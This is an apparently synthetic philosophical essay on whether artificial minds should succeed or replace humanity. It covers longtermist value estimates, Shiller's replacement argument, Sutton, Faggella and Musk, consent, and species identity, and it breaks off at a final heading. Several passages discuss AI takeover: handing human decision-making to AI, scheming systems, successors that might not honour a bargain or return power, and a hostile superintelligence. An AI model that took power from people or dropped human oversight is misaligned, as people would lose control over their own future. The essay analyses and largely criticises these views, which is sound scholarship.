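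Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art, science and politics. Mogensen thinks that judging a whole by its average rather than its total is more plausible for achievement than for happiness, so perfectionists may not want history to go on for as long as possible. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career would have been a greater achievement overall if Coppola had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. On some views, a feat is also worth most the first time it is done. If later humans mostly repeated what others had done, a perfectionist might prefer that we stopped at our peak and left new achievements to successors. However, the version of perfectionism that Mogensen discusses defines excellence as developing the capacities central to human nature, and it is unclear what that would require of beings with a different nature.

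Mogensen also doubts that conservatism, in Cohen's sense, supports humanity's survival as strongly as people suppose, partly because humans have destroyed so many other things worth keeping. His survey leaves the longtermist case less secure than Parfit's comparison suggests. Parfit himself later claimed only that our descendants might make the future very good.

### How much extra value could humanity have?

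The break-even probability could range from 1% to a level that can't be reached, depending on how much final value humanity has. Fanciullo thinks we have no principled way to determine how much it has.

He imagines two futures that go on indefinitely. In one, every life is barely worth living, and in the other, every life is barely not worth living. He supposes that people who believe in humanity's final value would call the first better than extinction and the second worse. If we start with the better future and make its lives slightly bad, one at a time, at some point it stops being better than extinction. If this happens as soon as the bad lives outnumber the good, humanity's final value is tiny, since changing one life is enough to outweigh it. If it happens later, we need to explain why it happens at that life and not at the one before.

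A defender could say that some things are too different to compare exactly. Neither Bach nor Einstein was clearly the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have changed that. Perhaps a range of futures is similarly neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo replies that the range must end somewhere, and that any endpoint we choose will again seem arbitrary.

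He admits that this does not show that humanity lacks final value, because there may be a correct point that we cannot identify. His own view is also less tidy than his argument implies. If only welfare matters, we still have to decide how many pleasant afternoons make up for a week of agony and whether a given life is worth living at all, and our answers can seem just as arbitrary.

Fanciullo is more sympathetic to such values in *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025). He distinguishes "outright" value views from "conditional" ones and argues that many conditional views can avoid the recent objections entirely, though they have drawbacks and face a challenge of their own. Suppose, for example, that humanity's survival adds value only if people's lives go well. However large this extra value was, it could never justify a miserable future. It could still count against replacing a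 flourishing humanity, which is when people are most likely to appeal to it.

### Machines with goals of their own

So far, the only uncertainty about successors has been whether they would be conscious and happy. In a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked about their goals. An unaligned AI does not want what humans want. Christiano thought a universe full of AI systems could be good because they shared our preferences, or because they flourished on their own terms and we could be happy for them. He also distinguished the ability to suffer from having preferences that would be good to satisfy. A conscious machine that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips might deserve kindness even if it would not be good to let it do so.

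Forethought, a research group, argues that surviving is only a small part of having a good future. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, summarises the group's *Better Futures* essays as finding that much of the future's expected value lies in a narrow range of nearly ideal worlds. To reach one of these worlds, a civilisation would have to answer several hard moral questions correctly. For example, the best future according to a critical-level theory might achieve only about 1% of the value that is possible on the total view. If the total view's best future contained huge numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living, it might be bad according to a critical-level theory.

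In a personal post written while a visiting scholar at Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog concludes that humans should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their minds. The blogger guesses that a world based on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steered towards any moral goal would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The blogger expects that humans would produce a world of this last kind if they stayed in charge.

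These fractions are guesses, and so is the claim that reflective machines would find the right answers where human philosophers have failed. But the post sets demanding conditions for a handover to AI systems. People would need strong evidence that the systems were not secretly scheming, and the systems would have to be good at philosophy, stable in their preferences, open to changing their values and already tested on less important decisions. After the handover, humans would have lost most of their power, but they would not have to die out.

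The post also proposes dividing up space. Present human values would govern the region around us, and distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. If 10^20 stars are within reach and humans keep the 10^11 or so in our own galaxy, they keep a billionth of the total. Someone who accepts the total view would give up almost nothing, and someone who wants the future to include human childhoods and family dinners would have a whole galaxy for them. People could therefore accept the division even if they disagree completely about humanity's final value.

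Humans would have to trust the successors to keep this bargain, because we could not force them to leave our galaxy alone once they controlled nearly everything. The bargain would also not satisfy anyone who objected to what the successors did elsewhere, since filling distant galaxies with suffering minds would be no better than filling ours with them.

### Objections and replies

Many people will object that the total view makes murder too easy to justify. More than eight billion people die in the killing case, but that number equals less than 0.01% of the 1.25 × 10^14 future human lives, so including the victims barely changes the break-even probability. The total view therefore hardly distinguishes the killing case from the dwindling case, and so seems to leave out something important.

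Longtermists can reply that the total view only ranks outcomes, so they can still condemn the killing. This is a good reply, but it means the size of the future cannot by itself justify a succession. It also does not settle the dwindling case, because nobody is killed in it.

Tiny probabilities cause a different problem. If successors could live 10^23 times as many lives as humans, as Bostrom's two estimates suggest, the break-even probability falls from one in a hundred to one in 10^23. We would then have to prefer machines that were almost certainly unconscious to a human future that we knew would be good. Longtermists often rely on similar reasoning. Greaves notes that, because the stakes are so high, even a tiny reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value. Anyone who rejects the argument for succession because it relies on tiny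 probabilities needs to explain why they should still count in the argument for preventing catastrophe.

Critics also doubt that we can predict the effects of our actions over millions of years. Greaves imagines helping someone across the road and, through a long chain of accidents, causing a dictatorship a century later. The effects of extinction are easier to predict, since an extinct species will almost certainly stay extinct. But this only helps us predict what a succession would destroy. The successors might change their values many times over a million years, so good evidence about the first of them would be much weaker evidence about the last.

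This uncertainty gives longtermists a reason to wait. In a future lasting a million years, postponing succession by a thousand years would reduce its value by about 0.1%. If successors built now had a 50% chance of being conscious, and a thousand years of research would let people build ones with a 51% chance, the expected value would rise by about 2%. So even someone who thinks artificial minds should eventually inherit the universe could want humans to stay in charge for a long time first.

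## The view that artificial successors should be welcomed

Successionism is the view that artificial minds may or should take humanity's place, even if humans then die out. One can arrive at it through the longtermist's arithmetic or by thinking of the machines as our children. Parents expect their children to outlive them and often hope they will do better, so perhaps a species could feel the same about minds it had made.

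### From mind children to worthy successors

The title of the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) refers to intelligent machines, which he presents as the offspring of human minds rather than human bodies. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, names Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as early authors who suggested that it could be desirable for such machines to replace humanity.

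The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, has since made the case most persistently. In 2023 he gave a talk called *AI Succession*. Clark (2023) noted in *Import AI 340* that nothing in the talk implied that the machines would kill us. Sutton expected that humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully.

In September 2025 Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that designed minds are the latest of four great stages in the universe, after stars, planets and life. Living things replicate, so people can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, whereas the makers of a designed mind would understand its intelligence and could change it on purpose. That account fits today's systems poorly, since engineers train them on data and often cannot explain what they do.

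Sutton thinks it is up to us whether to regard artificial minds as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship would not be enough reason to welcome them, since the Nazis were human and we would be alarmed at handing power to a future generation of Nazis even if they were our descendants. Sutton's remark also weakens the comparison with children. If we may choose whether to regard the machines as family, someone who chooses not to is not mistaken, and the comparison gives her no reason to welcome them.

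The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, in 2022. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. On this view, the best thing people can do is develop AI as fast as possible, even if this harms humanity. But even if the universe does tend towards intelligence, that alone doesn't give us a reason to help it along, just as its tendency to run out of usable energy doesn't give us a reason to waste energy.

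Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about what should replace us. His podcast covers how people should define and create a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take over. Sutton was a guest on the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. According to the NonZero Newsletter, a conversation Faggella recorded with the writer Robert Wright in January 2026 included a segment on succession scenarios to avoid.

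### An evening in New York

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel described it in Vox the following May. The organisers let her attend on condition that she named nobody she quoted except the keynote speakers. She reports that the attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy.

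Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. But the comparison alone gives no reason to let humanity end, because one torch can light another and keep burning. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

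The guests also disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who want to improve human beings with technology and keep some version of humanity going. Others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects to using a single label that hides the difference between transforming people and replacing them. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed letting AI work out how to merge with us and then control its own evolution. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through.

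A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human writing would in some sense carry on the human spirit. This is a weak consolation, because a library that outlasted us would preserve our writing more faithfully than any AI, and nobody would call it our heir. The researcher would have to explain what AIs do with the writing that a library doesn't.

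Samuel concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. Her account is good evidence that some people who build AI hold it, but weaker evidence of how many do, because the guests at a meeting on worthy successors are not a representative sample of their employers' staff.

### What Musk meant by a bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on and then has nothing more to do. In a post that Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates to 3 August 2014, Elon Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In the version on the quotation site Quotewise, he added that such a role was unfortunately increasingly probable.

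On 5 October 2026 he used the comparison again, this time without regret, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The statement was surprising because Larry Page had once accused him of speciesism for siding with humans.

Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took Musk to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples us on its way to the stars. The magazine asked his company xAI whether successionism was its policy and got no immediate reply. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects similar reactions. The AI researcher Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk was claiming that we are building a successor species. IBTimes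 UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) read the post more mildly, as a new version of Musk's old warning, and portrayed him as still worried about AI safety.

The sentence is about what would count as success for a bootloader. It does not say that humans are only bootloaders, or that they should die out once the machines are running. Musk's later remarks suggest that he expects people to lose control and hopes they will survive. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* reports that later that month he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could hardly stay in charge if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological, and that he hoped the AI would be nice to us. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) describes an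 interview with Tablet in which he suggested that humans could be a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence, and said he wanted to build American values such as freedom of thought into AI.

The critics are right that Musk now counts the spread of superintelligence as a success for humanity, but these remarks don't show that he wants humanity to end. His post is consistent with humanity being killed off, with it dwindling away, or with humans and machines sharing the galaxy, and most of what matters morally depends on which of these he had in mind.

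### Shiller's argument

The most careful argument for replacement is much older than these exchanges. The philosopher Derek Shiller published *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* in the journal Bioethics in 2017. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, love and creativity.
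2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that afflict humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. We will therefore be able to create beings whose lives are much better than ours.
4. We should not improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those generations will be.
5. If we accept this, we should also accept that we ought to improve the lives of future generations greatly when it costs us comparatively little, even if our choice affects who they will be.
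6. Resources are finite, and the land, energy, materials and effort that keep humans alive could support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
7. Humanity could come to an end without great cost to the people alive at the time.
8. So once we can create such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. He points out that evolution shaped our bodies for survival, not happiness, so it would be surprising if a designer could do no better. He also notes a precedent in the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial child. Shiller thinks his own principle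 gives a stronger reason, because every later generation would benefit, not only the next.

The argument depends mostly on the step from harm to benefit. Suppose a polluting policy would leave people in 2200 with lives worth 40 each instead of 60, and would also change who those people are. Nobody living in 2200 could complain that she would otherwise have had 60, because without the policy she would not have existed. If the policy is still wrong, it must be wrong because it means choosing 40 over 60. If we are instead heading for 60 and could reach 80 with little sacrifice, staying at 60 seems to be the same kind of choice.

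Shiller considers several ways to tell the two choices apart. Someone could say that polluting does something bad to the future while failing to improve it only allows things to be worse, but he doubts that this distinction has much moral importance. The difference between intending a result and only foreseeing it does not help, because neither principle mentions intentions. We also cannot say that the polluter pushes the future off its course, since the future has no settled course apart from what we decide. He adds that nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

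These replies show that benefits to future people count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. A fairly ordinary view explains why they might count for less. Suppose a decent life requires wellbeing of at least 50. People whom we leave at 40 lack something that everyone ought to have, even if they owe their existence to our choice, while people at 60 do not. On this view, we owe future generations a decent life and have some reason to give them more, but we have no duty to create the best-off beings we can. Shiller says sceptics might hold that we owe future generations little, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. But someone who thinks we owe them all a decent life can reject his conclusion without holding an extreme view.

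The premise about resources also needs more support than he gives it. It might be true on a crowded Earth, but if the successors could settle other stars, keeping one planet for people would use almost none of the resources available to them.

Shiller defends only the dwindling case, in which humanity ends because people have artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation is much smaller than the one before. He thinks nobody should force this on people who do not want it, and nobody should commit suicide. He argues that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial children. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do any of this, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing".

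He also says that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, a demonstration that some premise must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. They then have to decide which premise to give up. He warns that someone who says only that conscious machines are impossible has not answered the moral question and may have to face it again if the science changes.

### Three objections to replacement

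Shiller first answers the objection that imperfection is good for us. Difficult achievements seem to matter more than easy ones, and someone who could have whatever she wanted might be happy but have a life without much meaning. He replies that we could give artificial creatures limitations too, and choose the ones that make their lives better. He thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery, and notes that we don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more.

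This is a convincing case that human lives are less than ideal, but it makes the designers' task harder than Shiller suggests. He says we could create beings who have gambling problems, or who look for romantic love and mostly fail, if that would improve their lives. But a man whose father had deliberately given him a gambling problem would have a serious grievance, even if overcoming it was the best thing he ever did. No one is to blame for the weaknesses people have by nature, whereas a designed being could ask its designer to justify each of its weaknesses.

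Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that many of our faults come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need space and food, and we already farm much of the Earth's surface.

He may be right about the difficulty, but improving people helps those who already exist. Creating a being who never has arthritis does nothing for a woman who has it now. This gives us a reason to improve people even if building new minds would be quicker, and there is no obvious hurry if the future is long. The claim that artificial minds would need fewer resources is a guess. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and nobody knows how much power a machine would need to have experiences as rich as ours, if it could have them at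 all.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, who all share much the same body and psychology, and that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, some of which might recover without us. Shiller also argues that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off merely to make the world more varied. If these replies fail, we could keep a few humans in small communities.

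These answers work against someone who values variety in general, but they don't address G. A. Cohen's reason for keeping the Tintoretto. He would keep it because it is a particular valuable thing that already exists, not because it makes the museum's collection more varied. Shiller says that if humans have some value that machines could not replace, an obvious candidate is our naturalness, and that it would be arbitrary to give naturalness so much weight. But a Tintoretto is no more natural than a computer, and people still have reason to keep it.

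If a few thousand people can remain in small communities, humanity does not go extinct, and Shiller's conclusion becomes that there should be far fewer of us. Many people who would object strongly to extinction could accept a smaller humanity.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a more modest proposal in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). As Erler explains, they regard human extinction as a tragedy and do not want to bring it about. They think we should prepare artificial successors in case runaway climate change or a pandemic wipes us out anyway.

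Erler first worries that creating successors as insurance against extinction accepts defeat too early, since the money and effort might do more good if we spent them on prevention. The insurance could also fail when the threat is AI itself, because a hostile superintelligence might stop us from creating successors or take the computers they would run on. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might already exist and be able to resist it. But Erler points out that friendly machines capable of protecting the successors should be able to protect humans as well.

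They also suggest that the superintelligence that killed us might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler finds this unlikely because, in the standard accounts of such a disaster, the machine is probably not conscious, and nobody would have designed it to have a life worth living. It perversely pursues a goal we gave it, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

He concedes that it could be irresponsible to plan only for success. How much to spend on the fallback is then partly a matter of numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10%, and a given budget could either reduce it to 9% or provide a 50% chance of having good successors ready if the worst happened. Let the human future be worth 1 and the successors' future *v*. Prevention gains 0.01. The fallback gains

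0.1 × 0.5 × *v* = 0.05*v*

so it is the better use of the money if the successors' future would be worth more than a fifth of ours. If the chance of having good successors ready is only 5%, their future would have to be worth more than twice ours. An equivalence theorist would see no point in the expense at either price, since successors would have no loss to make up for.

Whether *v* is above zero depends largely on whether the successors are conscious. Unconscious successors would be worth very little as insurance, yet Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors might have no experiences. Erler asks how many of us would want to live extra years as sleepwalkers, unaware of everything we did, even if we became superb pianists or finished an ambitious novel that no conscious being would ever read. He suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI, since a world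 of conscious minds with our better qualities would be much easier to value.

### Inevitable, permissible, a fallback or a duty

People who speak up for artificial successors are often claiming quite different things.

| Claim about succession | Who makes it | What they would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| It is inevitable | Sutton | That nobody can prevent it |
| It is permissible | The lab researcher in New York | That it wrongs nobody |
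| It is a fallback | Lavazza and Vilaça | That successors are better than nothing, and worth the cost of preparing |
| It is a duty, or at least the decent thing to do | Faggella; Shiller, more cautiously | That we have strong reason to prefer successors to more humans |

Shapiro (2026) reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and step aside, which puts Faggella in the last row. Verdon's view is close to Faggella's, since he wants people to speed up succession.

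Sutton gave Patel four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable: no government or organisation can decide for the whole of humanity, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that power will pass to AI or to "augmented humans".

The last of these reasons is the weakest, because the most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. The cleverest physicists, for example, seldom govern countries. If power did pass to augmented humans, the result might be the transformation case, which many people would not count as the end of humanity. A species can also lose power without dying out, just as chimpanzees survive with no say in what happens to the Earth.

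Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it does not follow that bringing it about is permissible or a duty. Everyone's death is inevitable too, but murder is still wrong and no one has a duty to die. People can have a duty to bring about succession only if they could fail to do so. If they can speed it up, as Verdon hopes, they can presumably slow it down. There would also be no need to keep successors in reserve as a fallback if they were coming whatever we did.

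Sutton says in the summary of a talk called *The future of AI* that AI can be seen as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". That follows only if the next step is a good one, which Sutton believes it is. NUS News reports that he told an audience in Singapore the outcome would be an "unalloyed good". But he also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and if so, its inevitability is no reason to welcome it. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present situation is pretty bad, Patel imagined a Russian calling for change under the tsar, and said he would want to know what kind of change the man had in mind before supporting it.

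Believing that something is inevitable can still affect what it is sensible to do. If humans are going to lose their position, it makes sense to plan early for the comfortable retirement Sutton describes. The belief can also discourage people from trying to change anything. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule us. He did not want this, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he was sure nobody could prevent its arrival. Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people may be drawn to successionism partly because it makes such thoughts less painful.

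At a 2023 conference, Sutton discussed these questions with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that they agreed, among other things, that technology often seems to follow a fixed path, but that history is full of unexpected reverses and individual decisions can make a difference. Agüera y Arcas also said there was virtually no case on record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The extinction of the Neanderthals may be such a case, if our lineage contributed to it.

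### Who could consent for everyone?

Shiller rules out coercion, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed by some people on others. It is hard to see how the end of humanity could meet this condition. Torres says that about 8.3 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want digital minds to take over. That figure is rhetorical rather than a survey result, but nobody has suggested that anything close to a majority is in favour. Shapiro asks on whose authority humanity would be declared unworthy, and doubts that even a sizeable minority would go along with it.

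Even a majority would not be enough. Although voters can decide to build a railway that some of them dislike, they cannot decide that their neighbours must have no children. The dwindling case looks much better than the others because each couple decides only for itself and needs no one else's permission.

Decisions of this kind would probably not end humanity, however. Suppose that, of eight billion people, 98% chose to have no children and the other 2% had enough for their numbers to grow by 1% a year. Those 160 million people would grow back to eight billion in about 400 years. Their children might choose differently, but extinction requires almost everyone in some generation to forgo children, and a single community that kept having large families could prevent it indefinitely. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to natural children, so he should expect a world with both humans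 and artificial minds, though perhaps few humans.

The way people came to agree could also be suspect. If a superintelligence persuaded everyone not to have children, we would want to know whether it could have persuaded them of anything else just as easily. If it could, their agreement would mean little, just as a patient's consent means little when her surgeon can get any patient to say yes, even by telling only the truth.

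Artificial successors cannot consent to being created, but neither can children, and we do not usually think this makes having children wrong. People alive now have the clearest complaint, because attempts to build successors would put them at risk. A company that went ahead despite a 5% chance of getting everyone killed would be risking the lives of more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom it had never asked, and the hope of creating a worthy successor does not replace their consent.

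In November 2026 a similar argument broke out in public, though nobody in it proposed that humans should die out. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will.

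Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could lose this ability and still live long, comfortable lives, and the human population could even grow. Unlike extinction, a handover might also be reversible, at least if the machines would give power back when asked.

In one respect, though, consent is harder to obtain for a handover than for dwindling. A couple can have children even if all their neighbours decide not to, but they cannot keep living under human government once everyone else has handed it to a machine.

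## Whether artificial successors would continue humanity or replace it

Sutton hopes we will come to see artificial minds as our offspring, while his opponents say these minds would simply replace us. Both sides could be describing the same events. Whether artificial minds would continue humanity depends on what humanity is and, most literally, it is a biological species.

### Species as individuals

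Until the 1970s, philosophers mostly thought of a species as a kind, like copper. Anything with the right atomic structure is copper, wherever it is, and likewise anything with the essential features of a tiger would be a tiger. The biologist Michael Ghiselin rejected this view in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974). He argued that a species is a particular thing with a proper name, which he called an individual. It has no defining properties, and organisms are its parts rather than its members. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea, and according to Brigandt's *Biological Species*, it is still the dominant view among biologists.

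A human body is a helpful comparison. A woman's liver cells look very different from her nerve cells, but both are parts of her because of how they are connected. A matching cell in her identical twin is not part of her.

Hull's main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* presents it, starts from the premise that species are the things that evolve by natural selection. Selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to their offspring, so the generations must be connected in space and time. A species must therefore be a continuous thing that begins somewhere and eventually ends. In *On the Metaphysics of Species*, Crane (2004) objects that this shows a species needs unbroken descent to evolve, but not that it needs it to exist. Similarly, a car is by definition able to propel itself, and it needs fuel to do so, but it doesn't follow that every car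 has fuel. Crane thinks Hull's conclusion follows from some definitions of a species but not from others, and biologists use more than twenty.

Biologists have struggled to find any trait that all members of a species share and no other organism has, which is another, simpler reason to doubt that resemblance makes organisms members of the same species. Mutation can remove a trait from some members, and related species inherit many of the same genes. A child who will never be able to reason or speak is still human. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a boy's best friend may look exactly like him without being a member of his family.

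If engineers built a perfect artificial copy of human psychology, it would not belong to *Homo sapiens* on Hull's account, because it would have no human parents. But if our biological descendants moved into the sea and lost the power of speech, they would still belong to our lineage, and might even belong to our species. In the system that biologists now use to classify groups of species, new groups arise only when a lineage splits, however much an unbranched line has changed. Biologists who do rename an unbranched line once it has changed enough would call our descendants' change into a new species pseudoextinction.

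In the orthodox version of the same system, as Brigandt explains, a species ceases to exist when it splits into two. If settlers on Mars became a separate species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even if nobody had died, and it would be absurd to mourn such an extinction.

Hull also held that an extinct species can never return, because a finished segment of the tree of life cannot reappear somewhere else. Crane reports the objection that we would surely count beings genetically indistinguishable from us as *Homo sapiens*, even if they had evolved on a distant planet or scientists had made them in a laboratory without using human DNA. She doubts that biologists' usage can settle this, since they rarely have to classify such creatures. Children that successors grew from frozen human embryos would be easier to classify, because they would have human parents, however long dead.

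On the species account, artificial successors would clearly not be human, because a computer is not a primate. But we already knew that, and it is not obvious why we should care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes that the word "human" has several meanings, and perhaps a different one explains what people want to preserve.

### Humans without humanity

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes three situations in which humans survive but humanity arguably does not. In one, a catastrophe leaves only a man and a woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so that nobody can make art, do science or use complex language. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

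She suspects that most people would see little point in going on in the first case, and that people who worry about extinction would take little comfort in a happy couple's survival. The virus case seems to show that abilities matter as well as numbers. This suggests that humanity consists of what people can do and achieve, and of how well they live. If so, conscious machines that reasoned, made discoveries and flourished could continue humanity when no humans were left. Bostrom more or less accepts this, and sees no reason to think that the biological idea of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

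Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so losing any of these would end it. She includes bodies because we feel kinship with our own kind, a reason she bases on Williams's idea of the human point of view. On this definition, artificial successors would not continue humanity even if they could do everything we do. She concludes that a future of intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction.

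Finneron-Burns's definition has the strange result that humanity could end and start again. If the virus wore off after fifty years and people went back to writing poetry, it would be more natural to say that humanity had recovered. Her definition also implies that humanity would already be over under a cruel world government, even though people living under it might still hope to free humanity. It seems better to say that humanity survives in these cases but has lost most of what made it worth preserving, a possibility she considers when she discusses Frick. The cases still show that people want more than for *Homo sapiens* to exist, but not that people would be satisfied with the other things they want if *Homo sapiens* were gone.

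### Could some AIs be "some of us"?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli starts by asking what kind of thing each of us is. One answer, animalism, is that each of us is a human organism. Another, the psychological approach, is that each of us is a mind or self. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, along with your memories and character, you would wake up in the new body. This intuition suggests that you are not the organism you left behind.

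If animalism is true, no machine can be one of us. Sauchelli considers a broader animalism that also counts organisms of later species if they are suitably related to ours. Even this view faces a problem. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people gradually replace everything except their brains and nerves with artificial parts, perhaps planning to return to biological bodies later. Broad animalists would have to say that these people had gone extinct, and Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree.

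On the psychological approach, digital minds are excluded if only living tissue can produce the relevant kind of consciousness. But if what matters is how a mind works rather than what it is made of, AIs with consciousness and enough continuity of memory and intention could be some of us. Sauchelli describes them as perhaps our "exceptionally gifted brethren". The approach also implies that we could end without anyone's body dying. If our survival depends on memory, an event that erased everyone's memories might end us.

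Sauchelli doubts that AIs, at least current ones, can be some of us, because he is not yet convinced that our kind of consciousness can exist in digital form. But he thinks AIs might deserve moral recognition anyway, as some animals do. He is also unpersuaded by Finneron-Burns's appeal to kinship. He thinks that even if people feel kinship, there must be a good enough reason why it should matter to them when they choose between policies.

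The psychological approach seems too broad. If having the right kind of mind is enough to be one of us, then Greaves's unrelated aliens in another galaxy could count too. The species account has the opposite problem because it makes ancestry decisive and ignores what the descendants are like. To continue humanity in a sense worth caring about, successors would probably need to resemble us in some important ways and to have got those features from us.

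### Continuity without identity

Parfit's work on persons suggests how this could be enough, even if the successors were not strictly the same thing as humanity. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be him, and neither has the better claim. But if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that he had survived, and it would be odd if the survival of the other half as well meant that he had died. Parfit concluded that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Later people can be connected to us directly, as when someone remembers what we did or carries out what we intended, or through overlapping chains of such connections.

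Something similar could happen to a civilisation. Suppose half of humanity settled a distant planet and the two halves permanently lost contact. Ten thousand years later there would be two civilisations with different languages and customs, both descended from ours. It would be pointless to argue about which was the real one, and we would have no reason to grieve that the question had no answer.

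Parfit's claim is in one way easier to accept about civilisations than about persons. Many people think that a woman who dies does not survive through a copy of her, and that the copy is little comfort to her. A civilisation has no experiences of its own to lose, and it has always survived because new people take over from those who die. In the dwindling case, no one dies early, so continuity does not have to make up for that loss.

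Parfit's view about causes is harder to carry over. He held that continuity matters whatever brings it about, but Handfield's unrelated aliens would not be carrying on our culture, even if they happened to produce the works we had hoped for. Nor can anyone look forward to a civilisation's future experiences as a person can look forward to their own. So Parfit's argument cannot show that we should be satisfied with artificial successors, only that we cannot settle the matter just by insisting that they would not be humanity. Crane describes a view of species that has much the same effect. On this view, a changing species is only a succession of closely resembling groups, just as Hume thought a person was only a succession of closely related ideas, and talk of one lasting thing is a loose way of speaking.

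Continuity can also have terrible results. A government that controlled the schools could turn a free people into a servile one over several generations without any break in continuity. Mogensen suggests that people who care most about which values govern the future might add a further condition, counting future beings as human only if the steps that lead from us to them could be ratified, or properly endorsed. On this view, our descendants can become very strange, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". Giving up slavery after listening to the enslaved would meet this condition, but coming to love one's rulers because they had banned every other opinion would not.

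It is not obvious whose endorsement should count. Each generation might approve of the next step even though the first would have been horrified by the hundredth. If the steps also change what people approve of, later approval is easy to get. We could require that the first generation would accept all the changes if someone fully explained them, but that would limit moral progress to what they could follow. Each step probably has to be backed by reasons that are actually good, and people will disagree about which reasons those are.

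### One per cent a year

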